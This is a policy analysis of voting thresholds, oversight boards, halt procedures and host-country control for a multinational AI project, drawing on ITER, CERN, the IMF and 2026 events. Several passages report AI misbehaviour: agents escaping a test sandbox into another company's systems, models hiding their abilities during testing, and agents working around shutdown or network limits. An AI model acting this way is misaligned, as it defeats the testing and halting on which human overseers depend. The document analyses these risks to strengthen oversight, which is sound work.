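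During construction, the EU has three votes and the other six members have one each. A decision needs six of the nine votes. The EU therefore has a third of the votes, although it pays about 45% of the construction costs. It needs three other members to pass a decision, and it can't block one alone because the other six have exactly six votes. According to the Commission, the system respects contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member". This is supported by a count of swings, the cases where a winning coalition would lose if a particular member left it. The EU has 41 of the 107 swings, or 38% of the voting power, and the others have about 10% each.

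Once the reactor is running, the EU has six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A decision needs 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Japan and the United States each pay a little more of the running costs than each of the last four, but their extra vote never makes a difference. The EU can win with any three allies, and without the EU it takes any five of the other six. Those six therefore have the same voting power, 12% each, and the EU has 28%.

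The negotiators may have known this and wanted the third vote for appearances, or they may never have checked. Before paying a larger contribution for more votes in an AI project, a government should count how many more coalitions would need its votes to win. The adopted rules could differ from the draft, but any change would have needed all seven members to agree.

### Choosing a threshold

Founders tend to argue about voting weights, which are tied to money and national prestige. Petróczy argues that the threshold deserves as much attention and is usually easier to change. The IMF has 191 members and decides most matters with half of the votes and some important ones with 85%. Petróczy calculated every member's power at each threshold from 50% to 87% and found that power matches voting weight most closely at 58% or 59%. At a 50% threshold, American power far exceeds the country's share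 of the votes, but it falls steeply as the threshold rises.

The 58% figure does not apply to a small project. In the seven-member example above, the best fit was eight votes out of 11, or 73%. Petróczy also cites a proof that in any body with at least seven voters, a member can lose votes and gain power. This has happened at the IMF, where an amendment reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their power as measured by the Banzhaf index.

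A high threshold can also give a single member a veto, because the other members' combined votes may fall short of it. The United States has such a veto at the IMF. In the five-member AI project, A has a veto at any threshold above 60%.

An alternative is a double majority, which requires both a share of the weighted votes and a share of the members. The EU's council of ministers uses one. According to Kovács and colleagues, a proposal needs the support of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four members, so two or three large countries cannot block a proposal on their own. Forethought reports that part of the World Bank amends its charter with the approval of three-fifths of the members holding four-fifths of the votes.

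The table shows how three rules would divide power in the five-member project:

| Member | Share of votes | Power with a simple majority | Power with two-thirds of the votes | Power with a simple majority of votes and three of five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 43% | 33% |
| B | 25% | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| C | 15% | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| D | 12% | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| E | 8% | 0% | 5% | 11% |
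| Combinations that pass | | 50% | 28% | 41% |

Under a simple majority, B has twice as many votes as D but no more power. A two-thirds threshold brings each member's power very close to its share of the payments, but it gives A a veto, and only 28% of possible voting combinations pass. The double majority gives E real power and gives no member a veto, because B, C and D can together outvote A. It also moves power from A, the largest payer, to the three smallest, so A might refuse to join.

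A project could use both rules, depending on the decision. Requiring two-thirds of the weighted votes looks better for budgets, where members' stakes depend on what they pay. The double majority seems to suit decisions whose risks fall on everyone, such as releasing a model.

Double majorities can have strange effects when members join or leave, because the required number of states is rounded up to a whole number. If one country left the EU, 55% of the remaining 26 would be 14.3, so a proposal would still need 15 states. Kovács and colleagues cite research showing that such an exit would help small countries and hurt large ones. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) explains results of this kind. If six Western Balkan countries joined, the smallest current members would gain power even though their share of the votes would shrink. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well,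 every current member would have less power than now.

In the five-member project, a rule requiring 60% of the members means that three of the five must agree. If E withdrew, it would mean three of four, which is much harder to reach, and the remaining members might be unable to agree just when they had to deal with the withdrawal. The treaty could avoid this by listing the number of members required for each possible size of the project.

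### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52%, the eight other founders share 15%, countries in good standing share 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone, and the Banzhaf index gives it 100% of the voting power on them.

Major decisions, including deploying a model and changing the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought publishes the equity split but no power calculations, so the figures below come from that split. The United States has 52%, which is 14⅔ points short of two-thirds. The eight other founders have 15%, so the nine founders together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else, which may well be deliberate.

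The number of votes the United States needs depends on whether shares held by companies count towards the total. Companies may buy part of the 23%, but only countries can vote. If company shares count, the United States stays at 52% and needs partners for major decisions. If they don't, the United States could make major decisions alone once companies hold 22 points or more, because at most 78 points would then carry votes, and 52 of 78 is exactly two-thirds.

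On the same reading, the United States would have two-thirds of the vote from the first day. Until somebody buys part of the 23%, only 77 points can be voted, and the United States has 67.5% of them. Its share would drop below two-thirds only after other governments had bought more than one point.

The 10% for countries in good standing would be spread over so many countries that even India and China would get only about 0.9 points each. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so none of these countries would get one from this equity alone, and the plan does not explain who would cast their votes. If these 10 points also drop out of the total, companies need to hold only 12 points for the United States to reach two-thirds alone.

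The 1% rule could also deny some founders a seat. If the eight split their 15 points in proportion to national income, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2 points and the Netherlands slightly under one. Leaving the Netherlands without a seat would be odd, given its place in the chip supply chain.

MacAskill's plan includes a safeguard against the United States making major decisions alone. In the summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight, whatever its share of the votes. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This is probably an oversight, since the appendix is meant to spell out the same proposal, but a court or a foreign ministry would go by the treaty. Under that text, if the United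 States held two-thirds of the vote share, it could both make major decisions and amend the treaty alone.

Suppose China buys the whole 23%. The plan encourages China to join and does not reserve the equity for allies, and keeping out a willing buyer is itself a major decision. The United States still has 52%, so ordinary decisions don't change. On major decisions, China's power depends on two things the plan leaves unclear: whether founders must consent, and whether the 10 points for countries in good standing count towards the total. The table assumes that the eight other founders have equal shares and that nobody casts those 10 points.

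| Rule for major decisions | 10 points count towards the total? | US power | China's power | Power of each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes (draft treaty) | Yes | 49% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Two-thirds of votes (draft treaty) | No | 44% | 21% | 4.4% |
| Two-thirds of votes and six founders (summary) | Yes | 20% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Two-thirds of votes and six founders (summary) | No | 25% | 0% | 9.4% |

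In the first row, the United States and China can together settle every major question, even if all eight allies object. Without China, the United States needs all eight. China would have as much power over major decisions as the United States for less than half the money. In the last row, China spends the same amount but has no power, because the founders' consent already requires five allies, and the United States and any five allies hold more than two-thirds of the 90 points that count.

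Neither result seems to be what MacAskill wants. The founders' consent is the more important of the two points, since without it the allies can lose nearly all their influence to a newcomer. But consent has the same rounding problem as other double majorities. If one founder withdrew, two-thirds of eight would still round up to six, so the United States would need five of the seven remaining allies.

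### The case for an American majority

Forethought gives feasibility as the main reason for the 52%. The United States leads in AI and in economic and political weight, and the most likely alternative to a joint project is one that it dominates anyway. By this argument, the allies are not giving up votes they would otherwise have had. A majority also makes everyday decisions faster, and the need for the founders' consent limits American power over the most important decisions.

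The obvious objection is that the United States, with a majority of the votes, could decide any ordinary question alone, even if the eight other governments, which would pay for 15% of the project, all opposed it. Ordinary questions would include the annual budget and, as at CERN, anything that the drafters forgot to list as major. MacAskill prefers a coalition because each member will insist on checks on the others, but the other members would have no check on the United States in ordinary decisions.

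The draft treaty lists the major matters but has no procedure for disputes over whether a matter is major. If the board settled these disputes by ordinary vote, the United States would decide which of its own proposals needed its allies' consent. Intelsat's permanent agreements left such rulings to the chairman, and overruling the chairman took a two-thirds majority.

The feasibility argument is good evidence that Washington would insist on a veto, which any share above a third provides at a two-thirds threshold. A majority would also let it act alone, but it is less clear that Washington would refuse to join without that power. At Intelsat it accepted a 40% cap from 1973, though by then it had already made the early decisions it cared about most.

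Cutting the American share to 49% would look like a concession but change little at first. With the unsold 23% left out of the count, 49 of 77 points is still 64% of the vote. The United States would need a partner for a majority from the beginning only if its share started below 38.5%, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

A small double majority for ordinary decisions, requiring a majority of the votes and the agreement of any two founders besides the United States, would probably be easier to get accepted. The eight allies can vote yes or no in 256 combinations, and an American proposal would fail in only nine of them, those in which at most one ally agreed. The United States would keep its 52% and would almost always get its way, but it would first have to persuade at least two allies. The interim Intelsat rule was similar, requiring 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share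 for important decisions.

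## Who decides on training, deployment and safety

Founders who have agreed on vote weights and thresholds still have to decide which questions go to a vote. A council of governments can set policy, such as the budget and the kinds of model the project may build. Somebody else has to manage the project daily, and somebody has to be able to stop it, possibly within minutes. CERN, ESA and ITER leave policy to a council and management to a Director-General. Their treaties contain much less about stopping a project, probably because a faulty accelerator can do little harm beyond its site.

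### Councils and Directors-General

CERN's council decides scientific, technical and administrative policy and has to meet only once a year. Between meetings, the Director-General runs the laboratory as chief executive. The Director-General attends council meetings but has no vote. CERN's convention lets two-thirds of all members dismiss the Director-General. The same majority can delegate authority to act for the organisation, except in finance, which has its own rules. A joint AI project should delegate this authority on its first day, since members would have little chance to vote on who may act once an emergency had begun.

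ITER's Director-General serves for five years, renewable once, and drafts the budget, the project plan and the list of senior appointments for the council to approve. The ITER agreement (European Commission decision, 2006) also makes the Director-General responsible for safety. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from a government, and CERN has the same rule. This rule would matter more in an AI project, because some staff would be on loan from member governments and might have access to the model's weights.

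The Centre for Future Generations wants to copy ESA's division of powers, in which the council sets strategy and the Director General runs operations. ESA handles geographic return this way, with members setting the limits and the Director General correcting shortfalls. Under the Centre's plan, the board of governments would get quarterly reports but stay out of daily decisions. The Centre names the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as bodies that political interference has hampered.

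Strategic decisions are harder to separate from operational ones in AI. Giving a model access to the project's own code so that it can help with research could be the most dangerous step of the year, even though it looks like a decision for a laboratory manager. The founders therefore need to list the decisions that managers may not take alone.

### The host's consent on safety

Article 14 of the ITER agreement requires the organisation to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and protection against malicious acts, and its legal immunities do not release it from this duty. If the French authorities refuse a licence, the reactor cannot run, even if all seven members have voted for it. Under Article 6(9), the council also needs the EU's consent for any decision on these subjects. The EU can therefore block such a decision, but it cannot push through a plan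 that the other members reject.

A similar rule could help an AI project, since a national regulator works all year and is backed by the police. But the rule's strength would depend on the host country's law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. None of them fully settles who coordinates a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. In most countries, a copy of Article 14 would therefore give the regulator little to enforce.

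A host could also pass a safety law to block a release that would hurt its own companies. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would host half of the computing power and hold 52% of the votes, so a host veto on safety would further weaken the allies. It seems better to write the main safety rules into the treaty and limit the host's special consent to matters such as fire, power supply and site security.

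### Which decisions count as major

Forethought's draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, which need two-thirds of the votes. Several of them are about membership and enforcement, but four go to the heart of AI development:

- which company develops the models
- what limits to place on the model specification, the document that sets out the values and behaviour developers train a model to have
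- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights.

The limits on the specification should, for example, prevent a model from being loyal to any one country or person. It makes sense for governments to vote on such limits and leave the rest of the specification to the company. Loyalty of this kind would be hard to detect after training, and diplomats would be bad at drafting hundreds of pages about tone and medical advice.

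The list leaves out starting a training run, pausing one, and withdrawing a model that is already in use. These would be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone, even though the chance to pause is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting a single project. The draft partly fills this gap by requiring a supermajority to agree on a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties safeguards to what a model can do. If that policy specified when training must pause, the United States would need votes from its partners to adopt it. The draft does not specify what majority could change the policy later.

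Adding "pausing a training run" to the list of major decisions would make pausing harder, since it would then need two-thirds of the votes. The founders would instead have to require that majority for continuing a run.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes this approach. Her subject is a project run by the US government alone, but the rules would also suit several governments. The project would need a supermajority of its board to pass each of four checkpoints:

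1. Before pre-training, the long first stage of training that uses large general datasets.
2. Before post-training, the later stage that improves particular skills and adds safety features.
3. Before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research.
4. Before the model gets access to further systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. If the team could not make the case, the project would stop, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a watertight case may be impossible for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses are likely. But governments that had spent billions of euros would be under great pressure to accept a weaker case.

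The third checkpoint is the most important addition to Forethought's list. The draft treaty does not specify whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project. A model that helps design its successor could be risky long before any customer has access to it.

### Expert boards

In the Centre for Future Generations' design, politicians would make up the governing board, and two boards of experts would report to it. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to scale up and which models to release, but governments would approve significant decisions. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the project's main strategic choices and publish part of its findings. The Centre wants open political control because it expects governments to seek influence anyway, through unofficial channels if necessary.

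Both boards have a weakness. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help to write the project's safety and security framework and share day-to-day responsibility for following it, so when it audited the project's compliance, it would be auditing some of its own work. The Mission Alignment Board would draft a plan for adding new checks as models became more capable, but the Executive Director would have to approve the plan and could refuse a check on their own power.

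Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project. She argues that advice is too weak, citing the four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee on the use of the atomic bomb. They were not full members of the committee, and many other scientists on the project disagreed with their advice. She also describes a more powerful body, the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. Her proposed board could forbid a training run but would have no say over how the government used the model or negotiated with rivals. She admits that this boundary is blurred, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk an expert tolerates.

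Finding the experts is also difficult. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk. Familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how experts perceived the risk. She would choose board members for their understanding of catastrophic risk, which would probably produce a more cautious board than choosing them for their publications. Whoever sets the appointment criteria would therefore also influence the board's decisions.

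A joint project could give experts some power without letting them overrule elected governments. For example, releasing a model might need votes from five of nine governments if the expert board supported it and seven if the board objected. Ministers could still approve a release over the board's objection, but more of them would be accountable for the decision.

### Should the builder inspect itself?

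The IAEA inspects nuclear plants that others build and run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar separation, in which an American-led alliance would train frontier models and a different international agency would check that countries' AI rules were working. National regulators might in time have to approve each frontier training run in advance and each risky model before release. If the tests were unsatisfactory, regulators could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training.

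The main reason to separate release approval from development is that the people who approve a release may otherwise be the people who promised it to their ministers. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such an organisation to favour staff who are less cautious about the risk. A developer may also not have the best view of what its own system is doing, as one incident in July 2026 suggests. According to Perez, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when hundreds of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

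On the other hand, the builder's staff are usually the first to see signs of trouble during training, when an outside inspector may have no finished model to test. Few people can judge a frontier model, and each inspector with access to the weights is another person who could leak them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 US National Research Council report on this problem. The report recommended a clear distinction between assessing a risk, which means describing it accurately, and managing it, which involves value judgements. It did not recommend fully separate staff for the two tasks, because they might stop talking to each other.

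She would go further and create a team inside the project whose only job is to estimate the chance of disaster at each checkpoint. ITER is a useful model for the team's independence. Every two years, its council appoints an assessor who has full access to staff and records and reports only to the council. But the assessor examines the quality of management, and the ITER agreement does not mention safety as part of the job.

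A project with a monopoly would need outside scrutiny even more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that countries could continue to restrict a single global project, but that the project could become powerful compared with any one of them. With no competitor building similar models, outsiders would have less to compare its safety claims with.

If the same nine governments control the builder and the inspector, there is little separation between them, and a minister who wants a model released could put pressure on both. An inspectorate whose board included countries outside the project would be harder to pressure. It would also give affected countries a say over dangerous releases.

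Rivals could also inspect each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on large training runs. Runs above 10^24 calculations would be illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both countries would have to be present and approve in writing before training began. Neither country would have to trust the other, or any international official. But a similar rule for frontier training in a joint project would let either rival block every run for any reason.

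### The vote to start and the vote to stop

Suppose nine members with one vote each have to judge a new model. Each misjudges it with probability 0.2, whether the model is safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. If five votes are enough to approve, the project releases an unsafe model when at least five members get it wrong. The probability is the sum of

C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k)

for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. This comes to about 2.0%. If six votes are needed, the sum starts at k = 6 and comes to 0.3%. But four mistaken members can now block a safe model, which happens 8.6% of the time.

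| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe model approved | Safe model refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26.2% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.002% | 56.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 86.6% |

Requiring six votes instead of five to approve a model prevents about 1.7 wrongful approvals for every 100 unsafe models but causes 6.6 more wrongful refusals for every 100 safe ones. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, requiring the sixth vote is worthwhile when a wrongful approval does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If nine in ten models are safe, it must do more than 36 times as much harm. For a seventh vote, the threshold is 64 times if safe and unsafe models are equally common and 576 times if nine in ten are safe.

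A mistaken refusal might deprive the members of a better model for a few months. If the model could help someone start a pandemic, even 576 times that loss seems a low estimate of the damage from a mistaken approval. For a slightly improved translation model, four times is probably too high. It therefore makes sense to use different voting thresholds for different models, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. She would require a simple majority for decisions that carry little risk and are easy to reverse, and a supermajority for steps such as restarting training after a pause.

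The table assumes that a model stays unreleased until enough members vote to release it. Once a model is in use, it stays in use unless enough members vote to withdraw it. Suppose a nine-member project needs six votes to release a model and six to withdraw it, and five members think the model is dangerous while four do not. Neither vote can pass, so the model stays unreleased if it has not yet been released and stays in use if it has.

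With the error rate above, the chance that six members mistakenly vote to release an unsafe model is 0.3%. If the model is already in use, the chance that fewer than six recognise the danger and vote to withdraw it is 8.6%, about 28 times as high.

One remedy is to let any four members withdraw a model, since any four could have blocked its release. The chance of leaving an unsafe model in use would fall to 0.3%, but the project would wrongly withdraw 8.6% of safe models. Withdrawing a safe model is worse than refusing to release one, because hospitals and companies may already depend on it. Four members could also threaten withdrawal to win an argument about something else. Both problems would be smaller if four members could only suspend a model for, say, two weeks, and the full council had to decide whether to withdraw it before the suspension ended.

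### When everyone reads the same report

Nine governments would rarely make independent errors, because most would rely on the same safety tests, run by the project's staff, and their advisers would read the same summary. If all nine followed one report that wrongly cleared 20% of unsafe models, they would approve those models whether the rule required six votes or nine.

A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose all members follow the shared report a quarter of the time and judge independently the rest of the time, with each member's error rate still 0.2. The project now approves 6.5% of unsafe models if five votes are needed, and 5.2% if six are needed. Even requiring unanimity does not get the figure below 5%, because all members follow a wrong report 5% of the time. Requiring a sixth vote still raises wrongful refusals sharply, from 6.5% to 11.4%.

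The members would probably do better to pay for a second team of testers than to argue over the sixth vote. If they always followed the tests and released a model only when two independent teams had cleared it, wrongful approvals would fall from 20% to 4%, but wrongful refusals would rise from 20% to 36%. The teams would need different methods as well as different staff, because a model that hid its abilities during testing could fool both at once. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested and do this.

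Some proposals would use fixed test scores to limit governments' discretion. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) describes a United Nations body that would coordinate AGI research and approve deployment. Before release, a system would have to stay within its ethical limits in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios, obey every shutdown command and pass at least three months of observation.

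A score above 99.99% on 10,000 scenarios requires passing all of them, so a single failure would stop the release. But a model that breaks the limits once in every 10,000 cases would still pass 37% of the time. If it then handled a million similar requests a day, it would break them about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 scenarios without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in 10,000. A fixed score is still useful, because ministers cannot persuade themselves that a failing model has passed, but whoever sets the score has to check what a pass would prove.

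A limit on computing power is easier to enforce than a limit on what models can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer the second kind, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so their treaty limits the number of calculations used in training. Their ban starts at 10^24 calculations, while Forethought's draft lets members train outside the project with up to 10^27, a thousand times as many, without asking permission. Better training methods make any such limit out of date, so somebody must be able to change it quickly.

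### Who can halt a training run at night

If an engineer noticed at three in the morning that a model in training was trying to get around the limits on its network access, a council like ITER's or CERN's could not respond that night, and the Director-General would have to act. ITER's council meets twice a year, so the next meeting would be about three months away on average. A member or the Director-General can ask for an extraordinary session, but the council must first agree to hold one. CERN's council cannot discuss anything unless delegates from a majority of the members entitled to vote are present, which normally means 13 of 25 countries.

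An AI project would do well to give more people the power to halt a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a run at once. One contact person would carry out the halt. Contact persons would have no dealings with the model until their shift ended, so that it could not talk them out of it. The staff member who ordered the halt would report to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the board within a few more hours, and the board would decide whether to continue the pause or restart training. The US President could also order a halt. In a joint project, the Director-General and perhaps each member government could have that right. Forethought would give every founder's leadership a physical means of shutting down the data centres.

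The main objection to letting staff halt a training run immediately is that an employee working for a rival could keep stopping it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder version, in which staff can only request a pause and a team must answer quickly. She prefers the immediate halt because nobody knows how much warning a dangerous model would give, and she relies on senior approval for any halt longer than about an hour. The cost also seems bearable. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, as the blueprint projects for 2028, and lasts 90 days, an hour's halt costs about $3 million, and twelve such false alarms would add roughly half a percent to the bill.

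Such a rule has good precedents. Toyota's production workers can pull a cord to stop the line, and airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains. But people don't always use the power they have. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on a station escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. An engineer who suspects that a multibillion-dollar model is misbehaving has more reasons to hesitate than those riders did.

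Regular drills would help. The US government's CRITIC system sends urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The State Department still holds exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

Legal authority to stop an AI system is also useless without the technical means to do so. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. When a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for agents and physical harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The pattern for agents is plausible because an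 agent may have copies, accounts and running tasks in several places, and may work around an attempt to halt it.

### Confirming the halt and starting again

After the first hours, someone with more authority has to confirm the pause. Christoph would let the chair of the executive council and at least two deputies order a shutdown together, with a review by the full council within 48 hours. With only two deputies, all three people must recognise the danger. If each independently misses it 20% of the time, a shutdown would be ordered in 51% of dangerous cases. Letting any one of them order a short halt would raise this to 99% but produce many false alarms.

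Christoph also allows emergency measures by two-thirds of the members who are available, which is useful when some members can't be reached. Suppose only six of the nine members are available. If the rule required six of nine, all six would have to agree, which would happen 26% of the time. If it required two-thirds of those available, four votes would be enough, and the halt would pass 90% of the time. Only 1.7% of false alarms would lead to a halt. However, an official could call the vote at an hour that suits one side, so the treaty should set a minimum number of participants and require the whole council to review the decision.

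Some proposals give the decision to a single official. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting deployment, modelled on the World Health Organization's emergency committee. At the WHO, a committee of experts advises the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. This arrangement is quick, but it relies heavily on one person's independence.

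The treaty must also settle what happens if the members cannot agree after the halt. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten the limits on training immediately when delay posed a security risk. The new limits would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved them. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. If each independently had a 20% chance of misjudging a real danger and vetoing the limits, the limits would lapse in 36% of the cases where the danger was real.

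The draft lets the technical body pause a particular training run until it judges that continuing is safe. But it also gives each member of the executive council a veto over the technical body's decisions, so on a plain reading either government could cancel the pause. If the drafters intended an exception, the text should include it, because a government in the middle of a promising training run would have a strong incentive to read the veto broadly.

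Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the opposite default, in which training stays paused until the technical team presents a safety case and a supermajority of the board votes to resume. In the nine-member example with independent errors, a dangerous run would restart 0.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% if the pause lapsed unless six members voted to extend it. However, 8.6% of safe runs would stay paused. A project far ahead of its rivals could easily accept this, but one in a close race might lose its lead because of a false alarm. A sensible compromise is to let a short pause lapse by default when the danger is slight, and to require a vote to restart when a model has crossed a limit the members set in advance.

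The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic imposed a stop without a plan for restarting. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew the two models from everyone, not only from foreigners. Perez reports that the government cited a way around the safeguards but published no specific security finding. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method. The sequence was reasonable, but the company and the government had to improvise it. A joint project could agree beforehand on what evidence would allow a restart, who would check it, and which users would get access first.

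Restarting the model is simpler than stopping it if the project runs it only in its own data centres. If the blueprint's founders instead let each member run copies in its own country, a withdrawal order would work only if every member government carried it out.

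## Keeping the host country bound by the vote

A government that hosts the data centres can refuse a withdrawal order even when every other member obeys it, because it controls the local police, power grid and courts. It could seize the site, or leave the staff in place and order the company that runs the machines to act against the council's decision. An order is much easier than a seizure, and the US government showed in June 2026 how little effort an order takes.

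### The order of 12 June 2026

The US Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department relied on the export control regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had used such letters before to stop chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

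Under these regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If a joint project employed 3,000 people, 1,000 of them American, a similar order would mean that the other 2,000 and the foreign governments that helped pay for the project would lose access the same evening to every model running in the United States.

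The other members might not learn the reason. Anthropic reported that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Spencer Fane traces the order to Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards on Fable, the public model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another account, in which Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. A council can hardly judge whether a host acted in good faith while the host's motive is in dispute.

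Foreign users of Mythos, the stronger model, waited longest. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost that access within days. On 26 June the US government let Mythos return to selected American companies and agencies. When the department lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic was still working out with the government how to include international partners.

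The episode doesn't prove that Washington would treat a project owned by nine governments the same way, because Anthropic is a private company with no treaty behind it. Breaking a treaty with eight allies is a more serious step than writing to one company. But the government did accept considerable diplomatic damage. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments, while an American memo insists that no supplier should be able to do the same to the United States.

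The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet is an "export", since the weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers shared this doubt. The order ended after less than three weeks, too soon for the courts to settle the question. As of October, the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Allies would want to know this before paying for data centres in Nevada.

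### Immunity and headquarters agreements

International organisations have a standard legal defence against their hosts. Their members grant them immunities by treaty, and the host signs a headquarters agreement that sets out what its officials may not do. CERN has had one with Switzerland since 1955 and made another with France when the laboratory spread across the border. Such agreements usually bar the police from entering without the Director-General's consent, protect the organisation's property and archives from seizure, and shield its staff from lawsuits over their official work. An AI project's agreement should name the model weights, because clauses about archives were not written to protect a file worth billions.

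This protection would probably not have stopped the June order. MacAskill's project would hire one or more companies to develop the models, and a contractor normally has no immunity, so the host could send its order to the contractor instead of the organisation. The founders would have to extend the protection to contractors. They would also have to exempt access by members and staff from the host's export controls, whereas ITER's agreement defers to such controls.

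American law has further gaps. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 protects an organisation's property from search and confiscation, but the President can withdraw that protection by executive order. In 2019 Indian fishermen and farmers won a Supreme Court case against the World Bank's private lending arm. The court held that organisations under the Act have no more immunity than foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activity. Selling access to AI models is plainly commercial. A treaty could promise more protection, but American courts will apply a later act of Congress that conflicts with it.

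Even when a host country clearly breaches its agreement, the other members have little remedy in time. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the United Nations in New York. The General Assembly called this a violation of the headquarters agreement and moved its debate to Geneva. A joint AI project does not have this option, because a data centre with 100,000 chips cannot be moved in two weeks as a meeting of diplomats can.

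Immunity still seems worth having because it makes an otherwise routine letter from the host government an open breach of the treaty. That gives the host's own officials a reason to object and the other members grounds for whatever penalties the treaty provides.

### Half the machines abroad

MacAskill does not rely on the host keeping its promise. Forethought's plan adds three physical safeguards, mainly against the United States:

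1. Half of the project's computing power stands in the United States and the other half in other founding countries.
2. The leaders of all nine founders have access to switches that shut the data centres down.
3. If it proves technically feasible, the project encrypts the model weights and gives each founder a part. Six of the nine founders must agree before anyone can unlock them.

If the United States took over its data centres the day after the project built AGI, it would have half of the chips only until an ally shut them down. It would also have a set of encrypted files, but it could not open them without five other founders.

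The draft treaty attached to the plan contains only the rule on location, which requires half of the computing power to be located on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so read literally, the rule would allow every data centre to be located there. MacAskill presumably means the other founders, and a treaty would have to specify that.

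Placing half of the machines abroad would probably do more to help the allies carry on than to deter Washington. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. It could therefore replace the project's foreign half by taking over private data centres at home. The eight allies have no such reserve, but their half would let them keep running the model and perhaps train its successor. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) similarly advises countries that fear losing access to foreign AI to keep both the weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them.

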